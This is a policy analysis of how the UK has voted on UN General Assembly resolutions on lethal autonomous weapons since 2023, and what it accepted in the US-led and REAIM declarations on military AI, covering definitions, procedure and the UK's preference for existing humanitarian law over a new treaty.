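# UK votes and endorsements on autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly and in political declarations

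## What can a UN vote or a political declaration commit the UK to?

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Governments began talks on them in Geneva in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of weapon, and since 2022 have also discussed them at the UN General Assembly. The UK takes part in both forums. Since 2023 it has voted for Assembly resolutions on LAWS and endorsed declarations on military artificial intelligence (AI), but it has declined to support a new treaty. None of those votes or endorsements places a legal duty on the UK. They do carry political weight, which depends on what the UK means by its terms, how states produced each text, and what position the UK already held.

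### The definition and why states dispute it

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) have no internationally accepted definition (UN News, 2025). A definition would determine which weapons a ban would cover, including some that armed forces already own.

Most working definitions of autonomous weapons describe what the machine does. The definition in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 covers any weapon that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without "further intervention by an operator". For years the UK's definition was much narrower. Its 2017 military doctrine, since withdrawn, reserved the term for machines that could understand "higher-level intent" and decide on a course of action without relying on human oversight. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a House of Lords inquiry in April 2023, Watts objected that this set a technical standard that machines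 might never meet, and that it put the UK out of step with the states it hoped to lead. Enemark pointed out in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* that the broader definitions include some existing weapons, whereas the British one seemed to cover only systems controlled by a highly sophisticated future AI. A government gives up very little by promising not to build such a machine. A Lords committee had concluded in 2018 that the definition limited the government's ability to take a meaningful part in the international debate, according to *Lords AI committee*, a commentary by the British campaign group Article 36.

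In June 2022 the government began to judge autonomous weapons by what the people around them do, rather than by how intelligent the machine is. The test in the UK Ministry of Defence's policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), is whether there is "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person might supervise the weapon in real time, or might only set its operating limits beforehand. Watts notes that the Phalanx, a gun that defends Royal Navy ships against missiles, has an automatic mode in which it can detect, track and engage an incoming missile without immediate human supervision. That looks like an autonomous weapon under the American wording, but it can pass the British test because people decide when to switch it on and within what limits. The ministry gave the similar example of a ship under attack from hypersonic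 weapons, whose defences may have to fire faster than a human could react.

The UK has nonetheless endorsed the functional wording when negotiating with allies. In March 2023 it joined the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea in proposing draft articles to the CCW. These defined an autonomous weapon by its ability to "identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force" on its own after an operator has switched it on (quoted in Article 36, 2023). Article 36 objected to the word "lethal", arguing that death is a possible result of using a weapon, not a feature of it. In December 2023 a Lords committee urged the government to adopt the same wording at home to define a "fully" autonomous weapon. Ministers refused, explaining in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) that others tend to treat any official definition as the starting point for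 a ban. They also feared that a ban based on a system's capabilities would cover systems whose controls prevent them from using those capabilities.

When British ministers promise not to develop "fully autonomous" weapons, they mean weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility. A foreign reader might think the promise is broader than that.

### Votes, endorsements and treaties

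A treaty binds only the states that choose to join it. For the UK, joining normally means signing the text, laying it before Parliament under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, and then ratifying it. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works through protocols, each covering one kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers or incendiary weapons. A protocol on lethal autonomous weapons systems would legally bind the UK only if the UK accepted it.

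Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly, and a resolution passes by majority. Under the UN Charter, however, the Assembly can only recommend action to states, so a British vote in favour does not change which weapons the UK may legally build or use. The Assembly can give instructions to the UN itself, and these make up much of the practical content of its resolutions on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). In the first, for example, members asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views and added LAWS to the following year's agenda.

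Votes can also matter indirectly. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice accepted that Assembly resolutions may sometimes be evidence that states regard a rule as law, but said that large numbers of negative votes and abstentions had weakened that evidence in the resolutions it was considering. A government that votes yes therefore has a reason to state on the record how it reads the text, particularly if it thinks the text contains no new law.

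States endorse a political declaration without a vote. A group of states publishes a text, and other governments can add their names. An endorsement is a public promise that no court can enforce, but parliaments, allies and campaigners can criticise a government for breaking it. How much a government has promised depends on the wording, which may commit it to very little. States that adopted the 2024 text of the REAIM summits (on Responsible AI in the Military Domain) affirmed that military AI must comply with international law. Blanchard and Goussac (2025) observe in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* that, on further safeguards, these states committed only to more discussion and dialogue. Blanchard and Goussac judge the results of such initiatives too general, so far, to work as norms.

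### How a resolution reaches a vote

Resolutions on LAWS start in the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, where every UN member has a seat. One state submits a draft, and others may join as sponsors. Sponsoring a draft signals stronger support than voting for it, because a sponsor presents the text as its own. Austria and 42 other states sponsored the first LAWS resolution, and the UK is not on the list in Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023). Not sponsoring also has a practical advantage, because the Assembly's rules do not let a proposer explain its vote on its own proposal.

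When the committee comes to a draft, its secretary reads out who submitted it and who has joined since. Any delegation can ask for a recorded vote, which shows how each country voted. A delegation can also ask for a separate vote on a single paragraph, so that a state can reject one line and still support the whole. These requests are common. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023) reports 21 separate votes on eight drafts in a single meeting. Before or after the voting, delegations may explain how they read the text and why they voted as they did. When a state has reservations, this "explanation of vote" is often more informative than the vote itself.

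The committee then forwards the draft to the full Assembly, which votes again some weeks later. Only this plenary vote adopts the resolution. The tallies usually differ, sometimes because governments change their minds and sometimes because delegations are absent. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), the first LAWS resolution passed the committee by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, and the plenary by 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions and ten fewer states taking part.

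### Geneva or New York

The CCW has 128 parties (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*), so more than sixty UN members are outside it. Its parties decide by consensus, which lets one state stop a proposal that all the others accept, whereas in the General Assembly that state could only vote against it. Human Rights Watch blames a handful of military powers for repeatedly using the consensus rule to block treaty negotiations. It happened again in November 2026, when Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report of a CCW conference (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*).

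The forum also affects which questions states discuss. The CCW applies international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, to specific weapons. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), created by the parties in 2016, has discussed LAWS within IHL since then. In New York, delegations have also raised human rights, the spread of these weapons and the risk that they escalate a crisis.

The UK government's *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, submitted in 2024, calls the consensus rule "crucial", on the ground that any rules would have to apply to every country likely to develop such weapons, so those countries must negotiate them. The argument has some force, because a treaty without Russia, China or the United States would not bind some of the most capable armed forces. But while the consensus rule brings those states into the negotiations,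 it gives them no reason to agree to anything. The UK has not always insisted on universal participation, either. It joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which governments negotiated outside the CCW and which Russia, China and the United States have not joined.

Diplomats told Blanchard and Goussac that states supporting a treaty deliberately kept the New York process modest to avoid losing a small group of mostly Western governments that accept only the CCW as a place to discuss LAWS.

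### The UK position before the first resolution

The UK had rejected calls for a new treaty well before the Assembly took up the subject. In November 2021 a minister told the House of Lords (2021) that the UK and its partners were "unconvinced by the calls for a further binding instrument", because IHL already provided a robust framework for regulating weapons.

The UK Ministry of Defence explained its reasoning in a June 2022 policy that accompanied its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. It opposed any weapon that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement", and held that using such a weapon could not satisfy the basic principles of international humanitarian law. On this view, such weapons are already unlawful, but states lack a shared account of how to comply with the law. The ministry wanted states to build "norms of use and positive obligations"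 and to agree on the characteristics that would make it impossible for a weapon to comply. It doubted that they could agree on technical definitions of autonomy, and worried that technology would overtake any fixed rule. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) would remain its "primary avenue" for the discussion.

In UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, members of the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called it significant that the government's policy still recognised a line that weapons should not cross, but complained of a lack of detail and leadership. The missing detail is the main weakness of the British position. IHL requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants and to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, but it does not specify how much control a person must keep over a machine that applies force. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol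 I to the Geneva Conventions, each state reviews the legality of its own new weapons, and the UK's "context-appropriate" standard lets that same state decide how much control is enough. The government replies that the right kind of control differs between a ship at sea and a crowded city, so a single standard would be wrong for one of them.

The March 2023 draft articles fit this approach. They included a provision against weapons that by their nature could not comply with IHL, and the UK and its co-sponsors presented the measures as based on existing law.

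### The October 2022 joint statement

On 21 October 2022 Austria delivered the *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) in the First Committee on behalf of 70 states. The list of countries at the head of the statement includes the United Kingdom and the United States. UNA-UK welcomed the UK government's decision to endorse it in *UK joins states at the General Assembly calling for action*.

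The 70 states saw an "urgent need" for rules and measures such as "principles, good practices, limitations and constraints". They noted growing agreement on a two-part approach, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL and regulate the rest. They also wanted work on "internationally agreed rules and limits", where "appropriate and necessary". UNA-UK described the two-part approach as resting on a "legally binding prohibition", but the statement does not contain the words "legally binding". A government could sign it believing that existing law already prohibited the first group of weapons and that agreed good practice would regulate the rest. The United States also signed, although the Arms Control Association counted it among the states that had resisted a binding agreement in Geneva.

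Austria had aimed for breadth in the joint statement. According to Article 36's *Ground-breaking UN joint statement on autonomous weapons*, the drafters stressed common ground and did not try to resolve contentious issues, so the politics around the statement mattered more than its detailed wording. For the UK, the new element was mostly the venue, because it had joined a call in New York for CCW parties "together with all UN Member States" to intensify their work on the subject. Joining that call is slightly at odds with a strict preference for Geneva, but it is some way short of supporting a treaty.

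### The Secretary-General's 2026 target

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had long wanted a ban, and in July 2023 he proposed a deadline. His *New Agenda for Peace*, a United Nations policy brief, recommended that states conclude a legally binding instrument by 2026 to prohibit LAWS that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with IHL, and to regulate all other autonomous weapons. That October, he and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, jointly urged world leaders to open negotiations and finish them by 2026, UN News (2023) reported. He repeated the call in May 2025 in a message to informal talks in New York, which the United Nations published as *Lethal Autonomous Weapon System ‘Politically Unacceptable, Morally Repugnant and Should Be Banned’*.

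Guterres's two-part scheme closely resembles the approach the UK endorsed in October 2022, and the UK agrees that weapons outside human control are unacceptable. But it disagrees with him about whether existing law is enough. He warned that fully autonomous weapons could strain or even erode existing legal frameworks, while British officials said in 2024 that there was "no gap" in how IHL applies to them. The CCW conference of November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a ban, so states have missed his target.

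## How has the UK voted on autonomous weapons at the General Assembly?

The UK voted for all three resolutions on LAWS that the General Assembly adopted between 2023 and 2025. The United States voted for the first two and against the third. Each tally below gives votes in favour, against and abstentions, in that order. The UK and US columns show plenary votes.

| Resolution | First Committee | Plenary | UK | US | Voted against in plenary |
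|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | 164-5-8, 1 November | 152-4-11, 22 December | Yes | Yes | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| 79/62 (2024) | 161-3-13, 5 November | 166-3-15, 2 December | Yes | Yes | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 80/57 (2025) | 156-5-8, 6 November | 164-6-7, 1 December | Yes | No | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 resolution | 163 in favour | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

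Votes in favour in committee fell from 161 in 2024 to 156 in 2025, but eight fewer states took part, so the share in favour rose slightly.

### The 2023 resolution

Resolution 78/241 stressed an urgent need to address the concerns that autonomous weapons raise, in particular through the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Its practical measures were mainly requests to the Secretary-General to collect states' views, invite comments from outside bodies such as the Red Cross, campaign groups and industry, and report to the next session. It also put lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) on that session's agenda. A government could vote for the resolution without accepting that a treaty was needed.

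The US delegate told the committee that the time was "not right to begin negotiating a legally binding instrument", according to the verbatim record, the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023). She added that the United States did not support a parallel process outside the CCW, and that the best way to make progress was through the draft articles from March 2023, which the UK had co-authored.

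Russia agreed with much of this but voted no. Its delegate called the GGE "the only and best forum", said that IHL fully applies to LAWS and needs no updating, and opposed any binding instrument. The UK held similar views. The disagreement was about the Assembly's role. Russia believed that the sponsors meant to move the subject out of the CCW, whereas the United States was content for the Secretary-General to write a report that might help the GGE. The 2023 vote is therefore a better guide to whether governments minded the Assembly discussing the subject at all than to what they thought about a treaty.

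The committee also voted on individual paragraphs. Russia announced that it would oppose two paragraphs of the preamble, as well as the invitation to outside bodies and the agenda item. Iran abstained on the whole text, partly because one of those preambular paragraphs referred to human rights and the other mentioned an event that had excluded some states. It is unclear how the UK voted on the individual paragraphs or whether it gave an explanation of vote.

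### The 2024 resolution

Resolution 79/62 went further by calling for new informal talks in New York in 2025, where governments and non-governmental organisations would consider the dangers of autonomous weapons and possible measures to control them (Klare, *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots emphasised in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) that the talks would include all states for the first time. The UK and the United States voted yes, although both preferred to hold discussions in Geneva. Informal talks could not adopt a treaty, so neither government had to give up its objection to one.

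NATO members did not all vote in favour. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Türkiye abstained in the plenary, as did Ukraine, according to the country-by-country record in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). China, India and Israel also abstained. A year later, Poland and Türkiye were the only NATO members to abstain.

On 29 October 2024 a member of the Lords asked whether the government would support the resolution. Lord Coaker, a defence minister in the Labour government elected that July, replied on 12 November that the UK had "joined 161 other states in voting in favour" a week earlier (UK Ministry of Defence, *Autonomous Weapons*, 2024). The correct number is 160, because the committee's total of 161 included the UK. Lord Coaker gave no reason for the vote and did not mention a treaty.

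### The 2025 and 2026 resolutions

The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) sets out the four operative paragraphs of Resolution 80/57. In the first, the Assembly called for a comprehensive and inclusive approach to autonomous weapons and encouraged further exchanges among states. In the second, it stressed the urgent need to address these weapons "in the context of the objectives and purpose" of the CCW and to bring more countries into that convention. In the third, it called on CCW parties to work towards completing the elements of an instrument that the GGE was drafting, "with a view to future negotiations". In the fourth, it kept LAWS on its agenda for 2026.

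This text was in some ways easier than its predecessor for a government that preferred talks in Geneva, because it scheduled no new talks in New York and its main request was that the CCW finish its own work. The United States nevertheless changed its vote from yes to no. China abstained, along with Argentina, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

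Austria and 20 other states, including Belgium, Ireland, New Zealand and Switzerland, submitted the UN General Assembly draft of *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) in October 2025. The UK was not a sponsor. The draft affirmed that international criminal law applies to autonomous weapons, alongside international humanitarian law and human rights law, but the adopted text leaves out international criminal law. The objection to including it probably did not come from the UK, which told the Secretary-General in 2024 that individuals remain responsible under international criminal law when they use such weapons.

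In autumn 2026 the First Committee approved a further resolution with 163 states in favour, according to the Stop Killer Robots headline *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The resolution's text, the UK's vote and the result of any plenary vote remain unconfirmed as of early December 2026. Another UK vote in favour would be consistent with its earlier votes, but the total alone cannot confirm one because 30 UN members did not vote in favour.

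### Does a yes vote mean support for a treaty?

If any of these votes showed support for a treaty, it was the one in 2025, because of the phrase "with a view to future negotiations". A supporter of a ban could fairly argue that governments do not negotiate a treaty they think is unnecessary.

However, the paragraph does not specify what they would negotiate beyond "an instrument", which in diplomatic usage can mean a treaty, a political declaration or a set of guidelines. In November 2023, CCW parties told the GGE to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", and in the resolution the Assembly asks the parties to complete the elements within that mandate. The resolution sets no date for negotiations. The words "legally binding" appear only in the preamble, where the Assembly was "noting" the Secretary-General's calls for a binding instrument, which in UN drafting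 means acknowledging the calls without endorsing them.

In September 2025, 42 states told the GGE that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of its chair's working draft (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). Three months later, 164 states voted for the resolution, so at least 122 of them had not joined that statement. Some of these were not parties to the CCW, but dozens were, and they voted yes without having declared themselves ready to negotiate. The list of declared supporters has since grown to more than 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), and is a much better measure of who wants negotiations than the Assembly's tally.

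The phrase does mean something, though. At the Geneva talks in September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed a text that Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Two months later, the CCW's review conference had to decide what to do with the text. Tariq Rauf, a former UN nuclear official, told Deen (2026) in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028, not to "negotiate" one, and that they dropped a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" at Russia's insistence. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the agreement left open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

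Governments attach importance to the verb, and a government that opposed any negotiations had a reason to vote against resolution 80/57. The UK's vote in favour is therefore fair evidence that it can accept negotiations on LAWS at some point, at least within the CCW, but only weak evidence that it wants them to produce a treaty.

### The reasons the UK gave in 2024

The UK voted for the 2023 resolution, which asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, then used its own contribution to argue against new law. That contribution, *Input to UN Secretary-General’s Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, is the fullest British account of the reasoning. In it, the government acknowledged that some states and campaigners want binding rules because they expect autonomous functions to bring something to the battlefield that IHL does not cover, but replied that IHL is "technologically-agnostic".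 On this view, the same duties apply whether a soldier fires a rifle or launches a weapon that picks its own target, and the law already obliges states to review new weapons and provide legal advisers for their commanders.

Much of the submission concerns accountability, which critics of autonomous weapons worry will be missing when a machine kills the wrong person. The UK holds that responsibility cannot legally pass to a machine, that it stays with the trained operators who use the weapon and the commanders who direct the campaign, and that developers must meet a specification that lets users rely on the system. The government said this would require, among other things, technical standards, field testing, training, and new checks whenever someone changes the system or the setting it operates in.

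This identifies who is answerable but does not fully address the concern. A commander can be formally responsible for an attack that nobody could have predicted. How well a commander can predict an attack depends on the quality of testing and training, for which each state sets its own standards. The UK asked the GGE to agree technical and governance standards, which would reduce the problem, although states could still ignore them.

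The government also argued, without citing any cases, that autonomy can help armed forces comply with the law by improving the evidence and analysis behind a decision and helping people make it faster. Even if this is right, it is a much stronger argument against a blanket ban on autonomy than against the two-part treaty that the Secretary-General proposed.

The UK's position on human control in the submission is closer to the campaigners' than the voting debate might suggest. The UK wrote that human involvement must result in "meaningful human control", a phrase campaigners have used for years. But it defined enough control as whatever satisfies its own policies and ethical principles and its obligations under IHL. It also stated that no state should develop or deploy weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement. The obvious reply is that if the UK believes this, it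 could write it into a treaty.

The UK still preferred norms to a treaty. It asked the GGE to produce an authoritative statement of how IHL applies to LAWS, along with best practice, and it promoted the 2023 draft articles as another useful outcome. Either would count as an "instrument" in the 2025 resolution's loose sense of the word, which helps explain how the UK could vote for the resolution without changing its position.

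### Why the resolutions ask for so little

Campaigners have welcomed each resolution while regretting how little it requires. The Italian Peace and Disarmament Network, part of Stop Killer Robots, said in a statement carried by Atlas of Wars that the 2023 text did not call for negotiations, though it thought the vote built confidence. Human Rights Watch urged all governments after the first resolution to support urgent negotiations on a treaty, and after the second it argued that the record vote showed the urgent need for one. In 2025 Stop Killer Robots told the First Committee that legal red lines had never been more urgent, and that states committed to action "must support this resolution".

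Blanchard and Goussac reported that the sponsors held back because they did not want to lose the support of governments that accept only the CCW as the forum for this issue. If the draft had demanded treaty negotiations in New York, the UK might well have abstained or voted no.

The approach worked for the UK but less well for the United States, which voted against the 2025 resolution even though that text sent the main task back to Geneva. Restraint also has a drawback for the sponsors, because the easier a resolution is to support, the less they can infer from the support. They can cite more than 160 votes as proof that governments consider the subject urgent, but not as support for a ban.

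### Military AI and nuclear command

Two other resolutions from 2025 make the British votes easier to interpret. One, resolution 80/58, belongs to a separate series on military AI that began in December 2024 with resolution 79/239. The Netherlands and South Korea, hosts of the first two REAIM summits, introduced 79/239, which focused on uses of AI other than LAWS. Resolution 80/58 set up informal exchanges in Geneva on the opportunities and risks of military AI and on what states should do next.

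The Assembly adopted resolution 80/58 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The UK voted yes, while the United States voted no alongside Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The UK voted differently from its closest military ally twice that day, on LAWS and on military AI. Neither resolution required the UK to change a policy, but it was evidently willing to keep both discussions going without American support.

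By contrast, the UK voted against a new resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. In it, the Assembly "demanded" that, until the total elimination of nuclear weapons, humans keep control and oversight of the systems that command them, including any that incorporate AI. The First Committee had approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The plenary adopted it by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. Six of the world's nine nuclear-armed states voted no in the plenary: the UK, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic also voted no.

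Any reason the UK gave for this vote is unconfirmed. The UK is unlikely to have been opposing human control, because in a 2022 working paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it joined France and the United States in committing to keep humans in control of all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. It may have objected to the Assembly making demands about its nuclear command systems, or to the link with total elimination, but that is an inference from the wording.

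Whatever the reason, the vote shows that the UK does not support every Assembly text on AI and weapons as a courtesy. It disliked something about the resolution and voted against it, even though it had publicly accepted a principle the resolution contained. Its votes for the LAWS resolutions therefore suggest that it could accept everything in them, including the reference to future negotiations.

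## What did the UK accept in the US-led declaration and the REAIM documents?

Since 2023, the UK has endorsed at least four non-binding texts on military AI: the US-led declaration and the outcome documents of the three REAIM summits. All four cover much more than LAWS. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025) says that governments mostly discussed military AI in terms of autonomous weapons until 2023, and then widened the discussion to software that helps commanders choose targets, plan operations and analyse intelligence.

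### The US-led declaration

The United States unveiled its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* on 16 February 2023, at the first REAIM summit in The Hague. The February version contained twelve sets of best practices, and by that autumn the US government had not announced any endorsers, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in a journal of the American Society of International Law. A revised version in November had ten measures and dropped a commitment to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The UK had already made that commitment separately in 2022.

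Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, announced the declaration's first endorsers on 1 November 2023, while visiting London for the UK's AI Safety Summit. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) lists 31 countries that had joined by then, including the UK. Later that month the U.S. State Department (2023) named 45 endorsers besides the United States. By March 2024 the total was 54, according to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

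The declaration applies to "military AI capabilities". Steene and Jenks (2023), in a commentary with the same title as the declaration, explain that these include payroll and recruitment software as well as weapons, intelligence tools and decision aids. Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped to develop the declaration.

### The ten measures and existing UK policy

Three months after the UK's endorsement, ministers described British policy on military AI in the *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024). The table compares that stated policy with the ten measures. It does not show how well the armed forces follow either.

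| Measure | What endorsing states should do | UK policy in February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A. Adoption | Ensure that their armed forces adopt the principles | Ethical principles in force since 2022; detailed rulebook still to come |
| B. Legality | Take steps, such as legal reviews, to ensure lawful use | Legal reviews of new weapons already compulsory |
| C. Senior oversight | Have senior officials oversee high-consequence systems | General chain of command and safety duties |
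| D. Bias | Take proactive steps to minimise unintended bias | Near-identical commitment in NATO's principles |
| E. Care | Ensure that personnel take appropriate care | General safety and command duties |
| F. Auditing | Let defence staff audit data, methods and documentation | Ministry still working on data ownership in contracts |
| G. Training | Teach users and approvers what a system can and cannot do | Accepted as essential; licensing of operators under study |
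| H. Defined uses | Give each system explicit, well-defined uses | Reviews check that a weapon works for its designed purpose |
| I. Testing | Test throughout a system's life and monitor systems that learn | Testing in place; reviews still adapting to systems that learn |
| J. Safeguards | Be able to detect unintended behaviour and shut systems down | Operating limits and monitoring; ability to override accepted |

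The UK's existing duty on legal review was stricter than the declaration. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges the UK to review every new weapon, whereas measure B of the declaration mentions legal reviews only as one example of an appropriate step. The government said it would review a weapon again if an update materially changed it, but admitted that the process would have to adapt to systems whose behaviour evolves after deployment. Measure I specifically calls for monitoring of these systems.

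The UK's arrangements for senior oversight were less developed. Steene and Jenks illustrate measure C with the US rule that senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. The UK government told the Lords about its chain of command, its rules of engagement and the people who hold formal responsibility for safety. Those arrangements make somebody answerable for a weapon, but they are more general than the dedicated reviews the US requires.

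The Lords committee had recommended training to give operators the confidence and capacity to override a system's decisions. Ministers agreed, but said an operator does not need a software engineer's knowledge. They were still exploring whether to create a licensed trade of AI operators, an idea from the 2022 defence AI strategy.

Auditing may be the hardest of the ten measures for the UK to carry out. The committee warned that when the armed forces buy a model from an outside company, they may be unable to inspect the data used to train it. The government replied that the Ministry of Defence should keep ultimate ownership of its own data and that it was working to make this explicit in contracts. That protects the data the ministry supplies, but it does not let the ministry see what a company used to train a commercial model before selling it.

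The UK had already adopted or promised most of what it endorsed. This was to be expected, because the declaration drew on the Pentagon's principles for military AI and on NATO's, which the UK government says its defence ministry played a leading role in developing.

### What the declaration leaves out

The declaration does not prohibit any weapon. It has no inspections or other means of verification, and no penalty for a state that ignores it. Endorsers promise to apply its measures, make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about implementation, but each government decides what is appropriate. They also promise to promote the measures elsewhere, without prejudice to talks in other forums such as the CCW.

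The declaration also contains no general requirement for human control over an attack. Military AI must operate within "a responsible human chain of command and control", and the people who use or approve it should be able to make "context-informed judgments". Neither phrase would oblige anyone to supervise a weapon after launching it. The UK therefore endorsed a declaration weaker than its own policy, which requires context-appropriate human involvement, and weaker than the draft articles it had proposed eight months earlier, in March 2023, which included a prohibition.

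The declaration could reasonably leave out a single rule for human control, because one rule would not easily fit both payroll software and missiles, and a stricter text might have attracted fewer states. But the omission also makes the declaration a poor substitute for rules on LAWS.

### Follow-up and the second Trump administration

In March 2024 the State Department hosted the endorsers' first plenary meeting, with 161 participants from 60 countries. The endorsers planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. The UK was not a chair, and whether it contributed to the groups is unconfirmed. The government did not give the declaration much prominence at home. In February 2024 it gave the Lords examples of its international work on responsible military AI. It mentioned the REAIM summit, NATO and a partnership of 16 countries, but not the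 declaration, which it had endorsed three months before.

Whether the second Trump administration still supports the declaration is unclear. In a June 2025 report, summarised in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), the UN Secretary-General listed the declaration among current state-led initiatives. In February 2026, however, *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2026) described the declaration's capacity-building as work "previously done" and suggested that the REAIM summits take over some of it. If the US lost interest, the UK's endorsement would still stand, because each state made its own public promise, but the meetings at which endorsers were meant to compare what they had done would probably end.

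### The REAIM summits of 2023 and 2024

At the first REAIM summit, organised by the Netherlands and South Korea, government representatives agreed what the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023) describes as a joint call for responsible development, deployment and use of military AI. According to a note from the American Society of International Law, 57 governments joined, including every permanent member of the Security Council except Russia, which the organisers had not invited, so both the UK and China took part. A Reuters report published in the South China Morning Post as *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* put the number above 60. Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa did not join. The UK government later said it had "played a prominent role" at the summit, but did not explain what the role was.

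Signatories promised to keep discussing the subject and invited states to develop national strategies and principles, though the UK had published its own eight months earlier.

South Korea held the second summit in Seoul in September 2024, with the UK, the Netherlands, Singapore and Kenya as co-hosts, although Horowitz and Kahn name only South Korea and Singapore. The UK was one of about sixty countries that endorsed the resulting Blueprint for Action.

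Spain, which hosted the third summit, has published a summary of the first two on the REAIM website. The summary includes human responsibility for military AI and "appropriate human judgment and control, especially regarding the use of force" among the principles it draws from them. It also attributes a principle of "meaningful human control" to the Seoul text. Campaigners use "meaningful" to imply a minimum that every weapon must meet. The UK prefers "appropriate", which lets the amount of control vary with the circumstances.

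### The 2026 Pathways to Action

The third summit took place in A Coruña in February 2026, five months later than planned. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its outcome document, Pathways to Action, on the day, according to the Reuters report in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Several delegates told Reuters that uncertainty about US-European relations had made some governments hesitate to sign. RBC-Ukraine's *US and China refuse to sign declaration on military use of AI* lists the UK among the original 35. REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45 endorsing states, including the UK but still not the United States or China.

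Endorsers of the REAIM document emphasise that AI systems that support decisions "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". The document does not use the words "human control". How much human involvement is appropriate depends on the operational context, what the system does, how it works, and human factors such as training and fatigue. States and individuals, not machines, remain responsible for decisions. This approach to human involvement is very close to the British idea of context-appropriate involvement, and the UK could accept it without changing anything.

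In other respects Pathways to Action is more practical than the US-led declaration. It recommends that states keep audit trails, set up incident reporting, and consider clear procedures for investigating failures after an operation. It encourages each country to appoint a national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer. It also suggests that governments could share their methods of legal review and consider crisis communications to prevent unintended escalation. But the document only "invites" states, companies and others to do these things, and the confidence-building measures between states are voluntary. Several of them apply only where they are consistent with national security.

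### The Paris declaration on human control

On 11 February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a smaller group of states issued a declaration on maintaining human control in AI-enabled weapon systems. *Looking back at the AI Action Summit with Sofia Romansky*, published by the Dutch research institute HCSS, reports 26 signatories, mostly European. Whether the UK signed is unconfirmed.

The UK's well-known refusal to sign at the summit concerned the leaders' statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, not the declaration on human control. In a letter explaining that refusal to a member of the Lords, Twycross (2025), a minister, said the UK had signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity. She did not mention one on weapons, but this is only weak evidence that the UK did not join the declaration on human control, because her letter was about the leaders' statement.

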